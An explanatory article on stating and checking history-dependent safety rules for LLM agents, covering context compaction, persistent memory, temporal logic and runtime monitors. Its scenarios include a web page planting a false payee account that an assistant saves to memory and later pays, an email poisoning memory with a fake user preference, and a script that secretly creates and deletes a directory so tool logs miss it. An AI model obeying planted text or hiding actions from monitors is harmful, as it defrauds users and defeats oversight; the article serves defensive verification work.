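# Specifying and testing safety properties of AI agents that depend on long interaction histories

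## What it means for an agent's safety to depend on its history

A language model agent is a program that carries out tasks by repeatedly calling a large language model and executing the actions the model requests, such as reading a file, running a command or sending an email. A safety property is a precise rule about what such an agent must never do or must always do. A reader can check some of these rules by looking at one output. For many others, the same action can be fine or harmful depending on what came before it, such as whether the user approved it, whether an instruction from the first minute still applies, or where the agent got an account number. To state and test these rules, researchers have to work with whole sequences of messages and actions, which can contain hundreds of entries and span weeks.

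The model inside an agent retains nothing from one call to the next. The surrounding program has to resupply, as input, any history the model acts on, and may already have shortened, reworded or dropped parts of it.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program combines its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model either replies to the user or requests a tool call by naming a tool and supplying its arguments, such as a shell command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies to the user without requesting another tool call.

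*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes most popular agents as sharing a design of two nested loops. The outer loop waits for a user message. The inner loop alternates between model calls and tool executions until the model stops requesting tools. In the paper's worked example, a user asks Codex to fix a type error in main.py. On the first pass, the model asks to see the file, and the program adds the contents to its working state. On the second, the model identifies line 42 and requests an edit. On the third, it asks to run the tests, and the output is so long that the state exceeds what the model can usefully process. Some of the state must then be removed, which could include the decision about the fix, the details of the test results or the user's original request.

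The two loops correspond to two units, turns and steps. A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. A step is one action within a task, such as a tool call and its result. Bolin points out that a single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls, so an agent may build up a long history from one user message. A session is a stretch of interaction that shares one context and may contain many turns.

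*Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) puts the dependence on the past into a formula. After t steps the agent has the history τₜ = ((a₁, o₁), …, (aₜ, oₜ)), where each a is an action and each o is the observation that came back from it. Given the user's task x, the agent picks its next action according to

aₜ₊₁ ~ π(· | x, τₜ)

where π, the agent's policy, assigns a probability to each possible action. The formula is an idealisation. It conditions on the entire history, while a deployed agent conditions on whatever part of that history still reaches the model, in whatever form it now has.

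### Four places where the past can live

The context window is the text a model can read at once when it produces its next output. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes it as a working memory and gives its size as up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words). In the simplest case, the whole history stays in the context. Codex, for instance, sends the earlier messages and tool calls along with every new user message. But an instruction can remain in the context word for word and still fail to influence the output. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the window fills, an effect that engineers call context rot. Developers can also remove material on purpose. Some chat interfaces drop the oldest text first, and Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a setting that replaces the oldest tool results with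 placeholder text, so the model can see that it opened a file but not what the file contained.

Agents also write text for their own later use within a task, such as visible reasoning, a plan or a file of notes. This scratchpad often records the reasons for the agent's actions, which a list of the actions alone lacks. How long it lasts depends on the product. Anthropic by default keeps reasoning from earlier turns in the context on newer Claude models, but on older ones its servers remove that reasoning at the next turn. If an agent left a folder alone because the user asked it to, and recorded that reason only in the removed reasoning, it can later see that it left the folder alone but not why. A scratchpad can also introduce errors. If the user asked for suggestions about what to delete and the agent wrote "clean up the folder" in its plan, later steps may follow the plan rather than the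 request.

When the context is nearly full, most agents use compaction, which replaces the earlier parts with a shorter summary, usually written by the model itself. Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, says that the summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code but may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. Anthropic's *Context window* adds that some rule files load only when Claude Code touches a matching file, and that compaction summarises these rules away but preserves the project's main instruction file. Losing instructions matters because, as *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) observes, much of the context in real sessions consists of user instructions that exist nowhere else. In Codex, the replacement includes an encrypted item, so a tester cannot read it to check whether a particular instruction is still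 there.

The lost text usually remains on disk, but Tirmazi and colleagues explain that summarising it afresh for every query would be too slow and expensive. For a history of 800,000 tokens, they calculate that making a new 100,000-token summary with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model would cost about $13 and take about 26 minutes. So agents carry the summary forward, and the next compaction works on a text that already contains the previous summary, which means each round can only discard more of the original history. The program also has to choose what to keep before it knows the next request. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* advises developers to write their own summarisation prompt when the default summary drops something that a later turn needs, which helps if they can predict what that will be.

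Persistent memory, finally, is information that an agent stores in one session and retrieves in later ones. Each new Claude Code session starts with a fresh context window, so anything from last week has to come through some store of this sort. In Anthropic's *Memory tool* the store is a directory of files that the model creates, edits and later reopens, under a standing instruction to assume that its context might disappear at any moment. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, describe such systems with two operations:

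Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ) and cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Before session t, the operation ρ searches the memory Mₜ₋₁ for material relevant to the user's request xₜ and adds the result, cₜ, to the model's context. After the session, the operation U updates Mₜ₋₁ with τₜ, the whole of session t, to produce the new memory Mₜ.

Writing to memory and reading from it can both alter an agent's record of the past. When writing, a system may store a text exactly, reword it or keep a fragment, and Yang and colleagues use those three categories to classify what they find in memory. When reading, it retrieves only a selection. Claude Code, for example, loads no more than the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory index at the start of a session. A subtler loss is that of provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from and how it reached the agent. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) describes a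 plain memory store whose entries carry no source, so an entry merged from several others looks like a new note. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) examines the dangerous version of this, in which rewriting gives outside content more authority than it had before. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that falsely presents forwarding invoices to some address as the user's preference. An agent without memory that believes the email may leak one invoice, while an agent with memory may save the preference and apply it to every later invoice.

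### Traces and history-dependent properties

A trace is the ordered record of messages, tool calls and results that an agent produced and received. Definitions in the literature vary. *AgentLTL* (2026) defines a trace as a finite sequence of tool calls, each recorded with its tool name, arguments, result and position in the sequence. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) uses an alternating list of actions and observations. Neither definition represents user messages separately, which is a limitation because most approvals and prohibitions arrive in user messages. If an agent has persistent memory, its trace must also span sessions.

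Such records are often easy to obtain. Claude Code, for example, writes every message, tool use and result to a file on the user's machine. An evaluator can therefore judge an agent against the full trace, even though the agent acted only on what remained of it in its context, scratchpad, summary and memory. An agent can break a rule because it no longer has a fact it needs to apply the rule, or it can have the fact and break the rule anyway. The log of actions alone may not be enough to distinguish these cases.

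A history-dependent property is a rule that permits or forbids an action based on both the action and what came earlier in the trace. More precisely, there exist an action a and two histories h and h′, neither of which breaks the rule, such that the rule permits a after h and forbids it after h′.

"Never delete a file whose deletion was not approved" meets this definition because the command that deletes report.pdf is the same whether or not the user approved it. "Never reveal the password" does not, at least on a simple reading, because a checker who knows the password can detect a violation from the output alone. But the classification depends on how the rule is worded. If the rule is also meant to cover an agent that gives away half of the password in one reply and the other half ten turns later, it becomes history-dependent, because no single output contains the whole password.

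Dhodapkar and Pishori describe a common pattern of this sort: an agent reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it to someone outside the organisation. Each step is ordinary office work, but together they leak data. Their remedy is a checker that keeps a short running state, so it need not reread the entire history at every step. The state records the highest sensitivity level of the data the agent has read, the most powerful type of tool it has used and whether its actions can still be undone. Once the agent has read a credential, the recorded sensitivity level cannot fall. For the deletion rule, the corresponding state would be a list of items that the user has approved.

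Rules like this are older than language models. Basin et al. (2012) study which security policies a program can enforce by watching another program run, and they treat history-based access control, where permission depends on earlier actions, as a property of traces. But an approval that a conventional access-control system can record as a table entry may appear in an agent's trace as the sentence "yes, go ahead with those", and someone has to decide which files "those" covers.

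### An assistant with three rules

Consider an assistant with tools for email, payments and files, and with persistent memory. It has three rules:

- The approval rule: the assistant deletes an item only after the user has approved that item's deletion.
- The limit rule: a limit that the user sets at the start holds until the user lifts it.
- The payee rule: text from an untrusted web page never determines who gets paid, even weeks later.

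Suppose the user tells the assistant on a Monday that no single payment may exceed 500 euros until further notice, then asks for help with a folder of old invoices. The assistant lists twelve files it would delete, and the user approves nine. Later that day, while looking up a supplier's opening hours, the assistant reads a web page on which a stranger has planted a false bank account number for that supplier. It saves the number to memory. Three weeks later, in a new session, the user asks it to pay the supplier's latest invoice, which is for 480 euros.

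Under the approval rule, the agent may delete any of the nine files but none of the other three, although the tool calls differ only in the file name. A compaction summary that reads "user approved deletion of old invoices" would obscure which files the user approved.

The limit rule concerns an instruction that stays in force. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, call such instructions side constraints, meaning requirements or preferences that govern how the agent carries out a task and that apply until the user revises or revokes them or their scope ends. An agent can lose a side constraint and carry on with no visible sign of trouble, because the goal of the task remains intact. Their example, "do not delete any emails until I confirm", combines a standing prohibition with an event that ends it, so it is also relevant to the approval rule. Wang and colleagues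 define side constraints within a session, but the 500-euro limit applies across sessions, so the assistant must keep it in persistent memory. The assistant should also keep applying the limit if an incoming email says it no longer applies, because only the user can lift it.

The payment to the supplier satisfies the limit rule, and the user did ask for it. Only the origin of the account number is wrong. The payee rule is harder to check than the other two because the order of events does not show whether it was broken. A busy assistant will have read some web page before almost any payment, so the checker has to determine whether that page's text supplied the account number, possibly through a note that the assistant has since merged with others. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing evidence through agents, warns that safeguards which inspect only the current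 tool call or the final answer may miss such links.

The payee rule can also block legitimate payments. Motwani notes that legitimate suppliers do send new bank details by email, and a supplier might also post them on its website. In one of the set-ups Motwani tests, the program shows the user the account and its source before any payment that would rely on untrusted memory. Once the user approves, the account number counts as the user's own statement. A payment after that would comply with the payee rule, provided the user actually looked at the details, because the user would have decided who gets paid.

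### How researchers test such rules

A single-turn evaluation gives a model one prompt with no earlier history and scores its reply. For example, a tester might ask the assistant to write a fraudulent invoice and record whether it refuses. Under each of the three rules, whether an action is allowed depends on an earlier event: an approval, the setting or lifting of a limit, or the reading of a web page. A single-turn test contains none of these events, so the tester cannot tell from the reply whether the assistant follows the rule.

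Deployed agents rarely work in this one-shot way. *History Anchors* (2026) describes the usual production agent as a long loop over a growing log, often across several sessions and sometimes with more than one model reading the same log. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "temporal integrity" for whether a system stays safe across turns, memory updates and changes in deployment, and argues that developers should assess whole trajectories. It is a perspective article and reports no new measurements.

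The evidence comes in several kinds. Formal theory provides exact ways of writing the rules, chiefly in temporal logic, a language with operators such as "always" and "until". Some researchers check recorded agent logs against such rules. In controlled experiments, researchers fill a model's context with examples or long text and look for changes in its behaviour. In simulated conversations, a second language model plays the user for tens or hundreds of turns. Other experiments give agents long tasks and shorten their contexts along the way, or plant false entries in their persistent memory. Further evidence comes from observing deployed systems, where nobody controls the history. Researchers also compare how a model responds to similar requests in single-turn and multi-turn form. For the assistant, that would mean asking it to pay the supplier once with no history, and once with a history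 that includes the web page from three weeks earlier.

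## Writing history-dependent rules in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how events follow one another. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) proposed using it to specify what it means for a program to be correct. If a program computes a result and halts, its specification can relate the output to the input. An operating system is not supposed to halt, so its specification has to describe its behaviour while it runs. Pnueli concentrated on invariance and eventuality. Invariance means that something holds in every state the program can reach. Eventuality means that whenever one situation arises, another follows sooner or later, as when an operating system grants every request it receives.

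An assistant with standing instructions and persistent memory likewise has no single final answer to judge. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, notes that temporal logic dominates the literature on specifying what agents may do. The basic version is linear temporal logic (LTL).

### Rules that look forward

LTL treats a trace as a sequence of positions. At each position every proposition is either true or false, where a proposition is a basic statement such as *delete*, meaning "the assistant deletes a file at this step". Formulas combine propositions with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (implies), and with four temporal operators. At position i:

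- ○φ ("next") holds if φ holds at position i + 1.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds at some position j ≥ i, and φ holds at every position from i up to but not including j.
- ◇φ ("eventually") holds if φ holds at i or at some later position.
- □φ ("always") holds if φ holds at i and at every later position.

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) uses LTL to monitor language model agents. It takes next and until as the basic temporal operators and defines the others from them. ◇φ abbreviates "true U φ", and □φ abbreviates ¬◇¬φ.

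Suppose the developer of the assistant with three rules wants it to store every new spending limit at once, so that the limit survives into later sessions:

□(set → ○save)

Here *set* means that the user sets a limit and *save* means that the assistant writes it to memory. The operator ○ refers to the next entry in the trace, so an assistant that opens its memory file before writing to it would break this rule, although few developers would object to that. The operator ◇ means "eventually". If the assistant also handles refunds, "every promised refund is eventually paid" becomes □(promise → ◇refund), which allows any number of steps between the promise and the refund.

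The limit rule needs until. A first attempt is

□(set → (¬over U lift))

where *over* means that the assistant makes a payment above the limit and *lift* means that the user lifts it. This forbids such payments while the limit is in force, but it also demands too much. φ U ψ holds only if ψ actually happens, so a user who kept the limit forever would put the assistant in breach. The usual repair is a weaker operator, W ("unless"), which also accepts the case where φ holds forever. Barringer, Goldberg and colleagues, in *EAGLE can do Efficient LTL Monitoring*, define it as

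φ W ψ = (φ U ψ) ∨ □φ

and the limit rule becomes □(set → (¬over W lift)).

### Rules that look back

It is often easier to start from the action and state what must already have happened. Two past operators do this. ◆φ ("once") holds if φ holds now or held at some earlier position. φ S ψ ("since") holds if ψ held at some position up to now and φ has held at every position after it. The approval rule, in a crude form that ignores which file the user approved, is

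□(delete → ◆approve)

and the limit rule is

□(over → ¬(¬lift S set))

In words, the assistant must not make a payment above the limit if the user has set the limit and has not lifted it since. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pattern in a rule for a smart building, which forbids setting the temperature above 28 unless someone has switched maintenance mode on and nobody has switched it off since.

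The "since" operator, S, is also useful when the user can withdraw an approval. Under □(delete → ◆approve), an approval lasts forever. The rule should instead be □(delete → (¬withdraw S approve)), which allows a deletion only if the user has given approval and has not withdrawn it since.

A monitor can check past operators without rereading the trace. Barringer and colleagues define φ S ψ as holding now if ψ holds now, or if φ holds now and φ S ψ held one step earlier. For φ S ψ, the monitor therefore has to store only one true-or-false value from the previous step, however long the trace grows.

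The choice of propositions matters as much as the choice of operators. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduce RAS-Eval, a framework for testing agents against LTL rules whose propositions can refer to the arguments and results of tool calls and to the state of the computer, such as whether a file exists. In their example, an agent runs a script named audit.py that secretly creates a directory, and a later cleanup step removes it. The log of tool calls records only that the script ran, and the final state of the computer shows no trace of the directory. The rule □¬exists, which says that the directory never exists, catches the violation when it is checked against the state after each step.

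### What a finite log can refute

Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which state that some "bad thing" never happens, from liveness properties, which state that some "good thing" eventually does. Leslie Lamport formally defined safety first, and *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) later gave the first formal definition of liveness. "Safety" here is a technical term that describes the form of a rule and has no direct connection with harm.

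Let σ be an infinite execution, σᵢ its first i states, α any finite execution and β any infinite continuation. P is a safety property if every violation becomes irreparable at some identifiable point:

if σ violates P, then there is an i such that σᵢβ violates P for every β

P is a liveness property if no finite execution is ever beyond repair:

for every α there is a β such that αβ satisfies P

The approval rule is a safety property. Once the assistant has deleted a file without approval, nothing it does later can make the trace compliant. "Every promised refund is eventually paid" is a liveness property, and no finite log can refute it, because the refund could still be paid after the log ends. "Every promised refund is paid within three days" is a safety property, because once three days pass without payment, a later payment cannot undo the violation.

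Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the until formula ¬over U lift requires that no excessive payment occurs before the limit is lifted, which is a safety property, and that the limit is eventually lifted, which is a liveness property. The limit rule should include only the safety part, which is exactly what ¬over W lift expresses.

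LTL formulas describe infinite sequences, while a monitor has seen only a finite number of steps. Alamdari and colleagues handle this with three verdicts, following an established three-valued version of the logic called LTL₃:

- violated, if every possible continuation breaks the rule;
- satisfied, if every possible continuation complies with it;
- undecided, in all other cases.

The limit rule can become violated but never satisfied, because the user can always set another limit and the assistant can always exceed it. The refund rule without a deadline stays undecided after every finite trace, because the assistant could go on to pay all outstanding refunds or could make a new promise and never keep it. A monitor for this rule would never report anything useful.

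The alternative is to treat the log as complete. In the finite-trace variant, LTLf, "eventually" means "before the log ends". In Barringer and colleagues' software, an "always" that is still outstanding when the trace stops counts as true, and an outstanding "eventually" counts as false. Fu and colleagues instead append a final state that repeats forever with no further events, which lets them use a standard checker for infinite sequences. *VIGIL* (2026), a system that enforces rules on agents, expands a safety property over a finite recorded trace into a formula without quantifiers, which an automated solver can decide.

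Closing the log makes sense for a task with a clear end, but it is riskier for an assistant with persistent memory, whose work continues after a session closes. If an evaluator ends the log on Monday evening, a refund that the assistant promised on Monday and paid on Tuesday counts as a violation. Before each tool call, *AgentLTL* checks the rules that a partial trace can refute. It defers rules with an open "eventually" until the run ends.

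### Checking a rule by rewriting it

Alamdari and colleagues compute their verdicts by progression, a technique that rewrites the rule after each step. Let σ now stand for the set of propositions that are true at the current step. Then prg(φ, σ) is the rule that the rest of the trace must satisfy in order for φ to hold. The main cases are:

- prg(p, σ) is true if the proposition p is in σ, and false otherwise.
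- prg(¬φ, σ) = ¬prg(φ, σ), and ∧ and ∨ work in the same piecewise way.
- prg(○φ, σ) = φ
- prg(□φ, σ) = prg(φ, σ) ∧ □φ
- prg(φ U ψ, σ) = prg(ψ, σ) ∨ (prg(φ, σ) ∧ (φ U ψ))

The case for W has the same form as the case for U. The verdict is satisfied if the rewritten rule is "true", violated if it is "false", and undecided otherwise.

In the trace read, approve(A), delete(A), delete(B), the user approves the deletion of file A and the assistant deletes both A and B. Progression as defined above works on future operators, so the crude approval rule needs the equivalent form ¬delete W approve, which means that no deletion may occur unless an approval has come first.

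At *read*, neither *approve* nor *delete* is true, so the rule becomes false ∨ (true ∧ (¬delete W approve)), which simplifies to the original rule. At *approve(A)*, *approve* is true, so the formula becomes true and stays true for the rest of the trace. The deletion of B passes because the approval of A has already satisfied the rule.

The repair is to let the rule mention objects:

∀x (¬delete(x) W approve(x))

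This is a first-order rule, meaning it has a variable x that ranges over files. *AgentLTL* evaluates such rules by collecting the objects that occur in the trace and checking one copy of the rule for each. The table shows what remains of each rule after each step.

| Step | Crude rule | Copy for A | Copy for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | ¬delete W approve | ¬delete(A) W approve(A) | ¬delete(B) W approve(B) |
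| read | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| approve(A) | true | true | unchanged |
| delete(A) | true | true | unchanged |
| delete(B) | true | true | false |

At the last step, the copy for B rewrites to false ∨ (false ∧ …), which is false. The first-order rule requires every copy to hold, so the verdict is "violated" at the step where the assistant deleted the wrong file.

The leftover formula can also help prevent violations. After the user approves A, the leftover formula is ¬delete(B) W approve(B), or "do not delete B unless the user approves B". When Alamdari and colleagues predict a violation, they can insert a reminder based on this formula into the agent's prompt.

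Crude rules occur in practice, often because they need less information from the log. The most general rules of Kekatos and colleagues ignore the arguments of tool calls. One recorded attack that the researchers examine consists of a database search, a read, a confirmation of deletion and a deletion. The general rule reports no violation because a confirmation precedes the deletion, and it would do the same if the confirmation had concerned a different record.

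Binding the object sometimes requires facts that are missing from the trace. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider a shop whose agent must identify a customer before it opens an order. Their rule requires an earlier, successful identification whose result matches the owner of that order. Requiring only an earlier identification would be too weak, because a customer could identify herself and then ask about a stranger's order. The customer's messages and the tool calls so far may not show who owns the order, so the monitor looks it up in the shop's database.

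### Adding deadlines

Pnueli set aside the question of whether a system responds within 10 milliseconds or 10 seconds as a separate domain. Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) covers it by attaching time intervals to the operators and, like the file rule above, allows variables. The refund rule with its deadline is

□∀r (promise(r) → ◇[0, 3 days] refund(r))

A monitor can report a violation only when the three days have passed, so a log that ends on the second day leaves the verdict open. Past operators take intervals too. One rule of Kekatos and colleagues allows an agent to export data only if consent for that data is at most 24 hours old. A violation is any moment that satisfies

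export(o) ∧ ¬◆[0, 24 h] consent(o)

Their test log has consent at hour 0, exports at hours 12 and 48, renewed consent at hour 50 and another export at hour 60. MonPoly, an existing monitor for MFOTL, reports only the export at hour 48. The three exports are the same action on the same object and differ only in the time since the most recent consent. The researchers wrote this log by hand, so it shows what the language can express but doesn't measure how often agents act on stale consent.

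The consent formula describes the violation, whereas the earlier rules described compliance. The reason, as *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) explains, is that a monitor cannot confirm "always" while the trace is still growing, but it can search each new step for a pattern that involves only the past. The paper expresses one policy in Python, in the policy language Rego and in MFOTL, and checks that all three versions find the same violations on generated traces. This comparison guards against programming errors but cannot reveal a mistake in the policy itself.

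Other rule languages require policy authors to handle time themselves. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses Datalog, a language of logical rules over facts, which has no built-in notion of time. Rate limits and deadlines therefore require manual bookkeeping with timestamps. The paper proposes MFOTL-style operators as a future extension.

### From text to propositions

All of this assumes that somebody has already determined which propositions are true at each step. The component that does this is the labeling function, which has to turn a message such as "yes, go ahead with the first one" into *approve(A)*. Alamdari and colleagues define it as

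L : (I × O)⁺ → 2^𝒫

where I is the set of possible inputs to the model, O the set of possible outputs and 𝒫 the set of propositions. The function takes a non-empty history of input-output pairs and returns the set of propositions that are true at its end. It needs the history because the latest message alone may not settle the question. "The first one" means nothing without the list that came before it.

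Their soundness theorem assumes that the function L is perfect, meaning that it never assigns an incorrect proposition or omits a relevant one. Under that assumption, a verdict of "violated" or "satisfied" holds for every possible continuation of the trace. The theorem does not guarantee that the monitor reaches a verdict whenever one is available. For example, the formula ◇p ∨ □¬p is true of every possible trace, but plain progression leaves it unchanged for as long as p is false, so the monitor keeps reporting "undecided". Formal methods researchers regard such cases as rare in real specifications.

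The assumption of a perfect labeler is much harder to accept. Suppose the labeler wrongly returns approve(B) along with approve(A) for the user's message in the trace above. The copy of the rule for B becomes true at the second step and stays true, so the monitor misses the deletion of B and any later ones. If the labeler omits approve(A) instead, the monitor reports a false violation at the third step, and that verdict is also permanent. Alamdari and colleagues therefore offer a variant that restarts the rule after each verdict, which lets monitoring continue but does not correct the earlier verdict.

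Some systems avoid the problem by restricting what propositions can mention. Fu and colleagues allow only simple tests, such as whether a tool has a given name or whether a result contains a given string. A program can evaluate these without error, but the tests will not detect an approval in free text. *Sapien* (2026), whose policies describe permitted sequences of tool calls, also allows conditions in ordinary language, which a language model classifier evaluates. This permits a wider range of rules, but those conditions are no longer guaranteed to be evaluated correctly.

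A second translation happens earlier, when someone turns the written policy into a formula. Kamath and colleagues give the example of a shop that sends refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Their formula accepts the original method or any method whose name contains "gift_card". They describe this as a faithful translation, but the formula doesn't check that the card already exists, so that requirement is lost unless the refund tool checks it separately. Language models can draft such formulas, with mixed results. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, had the correct meaning. The rate for short temporal rules in LTL may be quite different.

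### Rules that compare two runs

The payee rule is that text from an untrusted web page never determines who gets paid. Checking it requires knowing whether the payment would have gone to the same account if the page had contained a different account number, or none, and the log of one run does not contain that information.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general account of rules that apply to a system's traces as a group. A trace property is a set of permitted traces, and a system satisfies it if each of its traces belongs to the set. "Never write to the network after reading a file" is a trace property. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the set of all its traces is one of those sets. The paper's main example is noninterference, a confidentiality policy under which the commands of users with high clearance don't affect what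 users with low clearance observe. A trace containing high-clearance commands is acceptable only if the system also has a trace without them that looks the same to low-clearance users.

For the payee rule, untrusted text takes the place of the secret commands, and payments take the place of the observations. LTL cannot express the result because its formulas refer to one trace at a time. A group that included Micinski, Rabe and Sánchez (2014) introduced HyperLTL, which adds quantifiers over traces. With π and π′ standing for two runs of the assistant, the rule is roughly

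∀π ∀π′ (□(trusted inputs agree) → □(payments agree))

If two runs receive the same trusted inputs, they must make the same payments, whatever the untrusted pages contained.

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) prove in *Local Allow, Global Deny* that no monitor that examines runs one at a time can check rules of this kind without false alarms. Their example is a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Suppose two runs have the same free slots and differ only in the hidden reason for a busy one. If the assistant offers one free slot in the first run and another in the second, each message is acceptable by itself, and the leak is visible only when the two are compared. A single run cannot differ from itself, so it always complies with the rule when examined alone. A monitor that never flags a compliant run therefore flags nothing. The same argument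 applies to the payee rule when its author states it as independence.

One practical response is to replace independence with a stricter rule about single runs. In taint tracking, a program marks data from untrusted sources and follows the marks as the agent copies the data. The payee rule then becomes "no marked value ever reaches the account field of a payment", which is an ordinary safety property. This rule blocks some harmless payments, for example when the web page gave the correct number and the supplier's invoice gave the same one. It also misses some harmful influence. Text on a page might lead the assistant to choose the wrong one of two accounts already in the address book, without any of that text reaching the payment. Pandey and colleagues note that a monitor that also tracked this indirect influence would reject nearly every disclosure made after the agent read the protected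 information.

Another response is to run the assistant twice, with and without the planted text. A tester can do this, but a monitor in a deployed product usually cannot. But language models choose their outputs partly at random, so two runs may differ by chance. Pandey and colleagues therefore replace exact agreement with statistical independence, which requires that the untrusted text not change the probabilities of the outcomes when the trusted inputs are the same. Repeated runs can provide evidence about whether this requirement holds, but they cannot settle it with certainty.

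Strict independence would also forbid paying an account whose number came from a web page, even after the user has seen and confirmed the number. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for securing an agent's persistent memory, therefore defines noninterference relative to the record of what the assistant displayed to the user. For any given record, untrusted memory must have no further hidden influence.

### Rates and judgments of meaning

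Gradual drift is a change in how often something happens. Let pₖ be the probability that the assistant breaks the approval rule at turn k. A rule against drift might require p₂₀₀ to be at most one percentage point higher than p₁. The log of a single conversation records only whether the assistant broke the approval rule at turn 200, so p₂₀₀ can't be read from it.

Clarkson and Schneider draw the same distinction for response times. "The mean response time in each run is under one second" is a trace property, because one log is enough to check it. "The mean over all runs is under one second" is a hyperproperty, because slow responses in one run are acceptable if other runs are fast enough. Some monitoring languages can count within a trace. Barringer and colleagues show how to express that a condition holds in at least a given share of a log's steps. That would detect an assistant that breaks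 a rule more and more often within one long conversation, provided the violations are frequent enough to count. Estimating the probability of rare violations requires data from many conversations. Probabilistic logics such as PCTL, which Dantas and colleagues list among the alternatives to LTL, can state a bound on a probability, but someone still has to estimate that probability.

For rules about the meaning of a reply, the main difficulty is labeling the replies. "The assistant never encourages a delusion" has the simple formula □¬encourage, but almost all the work is in deciding when *encourage* is true. Kekatos and colleagues call such rules content-semantic and say their monitor cannot judge them. Temporal logic can still help once a person or a model has supplied the labels. For example, □(affirm → ¬◆voice) means that after the user has voiced a particular false belief, no reply affirms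 it.

But the labels may also depend on the distant past. "You are right to be careful" is ordinary reassurance in most conversations, but it may reinforce a delusion if the user said forty turns earlier that their neighbours send messages through the walls. A labeling function can by definition read the whole history, so a sufficiently good labeler could tell the two cases apart. However, it would then have to connect events across forty turns by itself, which the temporal formula was meant to do.

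## Checking agent logs against temporal rules

The simplest way to check a log is to have a language model, called an LLM judge, read it along with the rules in plain English and list the steps that broke a rule. Nobody has to write formulas, but the judge must both recognise each event and keep track of the order of events across the whole log. Alamdari and colleagues tested whether separating these tasks works better. In their system, TRAC, a language model only labels each step, and a program then computes the verdict by progression.

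### Labelers and judges

Alamdari and colleagues collected logs from language model agents in three simulated environments: a delivery-planning puzzle, a text game about cooking and a text game about school science experiments. The agents knew the rules and had instructions to follow them, but sometimes broke them. For example, one delivery rule requires package 2 to arrive before package 1, and one cooking rule requires an agent that takes an item to examine it in the next step. The researchers audited the logs in several ways and compared the results over 40 runs using the F1 score, which falls with both missed violations and false alarms.

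TRAC scored highest in all three environments. Even with a small labeler, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, it matched or beat much larger models used as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Giving the judges a correct list of which propositions were true at each step did not reliably improve their scores, so their main difficulty seems to have been combining the events rather than recognising them.

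The answer key for this comparison came from a TRAC monitor with perfect labels, which gives TRAC some advantage. The monitor restarts a rule after each violation. Suppose a rule allows a package to be loaded at most once, and an agent loads it three times. Depending on how the formula encodes loading, the restarted monitor may treat the third loading as a first one and accept it. A judge that flags the third loading, as most readers of the English rule would, then loses points.

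The labels were also less reliable than the overall result suggests. Accuracy was 98 to 99 percent in the science game and 87 to 99 percent in the cooking game, but only 77 to 79 percent in the delivery puzzle. An error rate of more than one in five is hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of language models as highly effective labelers. All six models did about equally badly on the delivery puzzle, so a stronger model might not help. Accuracy may be low because several delivery rules concern the state of the truck, such as whether a loading area is free, which the text of a single action does not reveal.

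To find out what makes whole logs difficult, Alamdari and colleagues generated artificial ones in which each step lists random attributes, such as a red oval, the number 19 and a deer. They asked models whether event A occurs and event B follows at some later step:

◇(A ∧ ○◇B)

Half of the logs satisfied the rule, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. The gap between A and B ranged from 1 to 1,000 steps. Smaller models began to make more errors at a gap of about ten steps, and their accuracy eventually fell close to 50 percent. Frontier models stayed accurate on this rule, but their accuracy fell with distance on a rule with sixteen alternative sequences of events. Accuracy also fell as the number of rules grew from 1 to 20 and as each step described more objects. Wording the rules more precisely, or adding the LTL formula, did not reliably help.

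The judges in the audits were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones can probably handle longer gaps. The judges in the artificial test also had no tools. A judge that can write and run a short program could search the log for A and B exactly, but it would then be building a formal monitor. The approval rule for one file has the same simple form as the rule that frontier models already handled well. A monitor is therefore easier to justify for an assistant with many rules and files than for one with a single rule and a long gap.

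### Stopping a violation before it happens

A monitor that detects violations only after they happen cannot prevent irreversible ones, such as deleting a file. Alamdari and colleagues therefore extended TRAC to sample possible continuations up to three steps ahead and estimate how likely a violation is. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the program can sample five outputs and keep the one with the fewest predicted violations, add a reminder to the prompt, or have a copy of the model choose the action, given the rules but not the task.

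For every combination of model and environment, at least one of these methods reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance. However, the method that works may differ between combinations, and a developer has to choose one in advance. The forecast assumes that no new input arrives during the sampled steps, so it cannot account for a web page that the agent has not yet read.

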